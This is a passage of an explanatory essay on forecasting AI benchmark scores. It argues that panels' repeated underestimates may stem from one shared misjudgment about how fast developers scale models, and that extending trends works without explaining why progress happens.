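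Random error alone can't easily explain why panels have so often underestimated progress, since it should produce overestimates as well. However, forecasts about different benchmarks aren't independent. Scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge all rise when developers train larger models for longer, so someone who underestimates how quickly developers will do this will guess too low on every benchmark. Ten low forecasts might therefore result from one mistake about the pace of progress, made during a few unusually fast years.

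Researchers could separate these explanations by asking forecasters to predict how much money and computing developers will use, and then to predict test scores for several possible amounts of each. If forecasters were wrong about spending but right about the scores for the amounts actually used, they would have misjudged investment. If they predicted spending correctly but still got the scores wrong, they would have misjudged either the engineering or what the tasks require. The panels described here were mostly asked for the final score alone, so researchers can't tell from their results which part went wrong.

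People can forecast AI systems' test scores by extending a trend, without knowing what the tasks require, and they sometimes get within a factor of two or three. The argument that people need to understand intelligence to forecast it is therefore too strong. But extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. A forecaster who doesn't know why larger models get better has no good way of telling when making them larger will stop helping.
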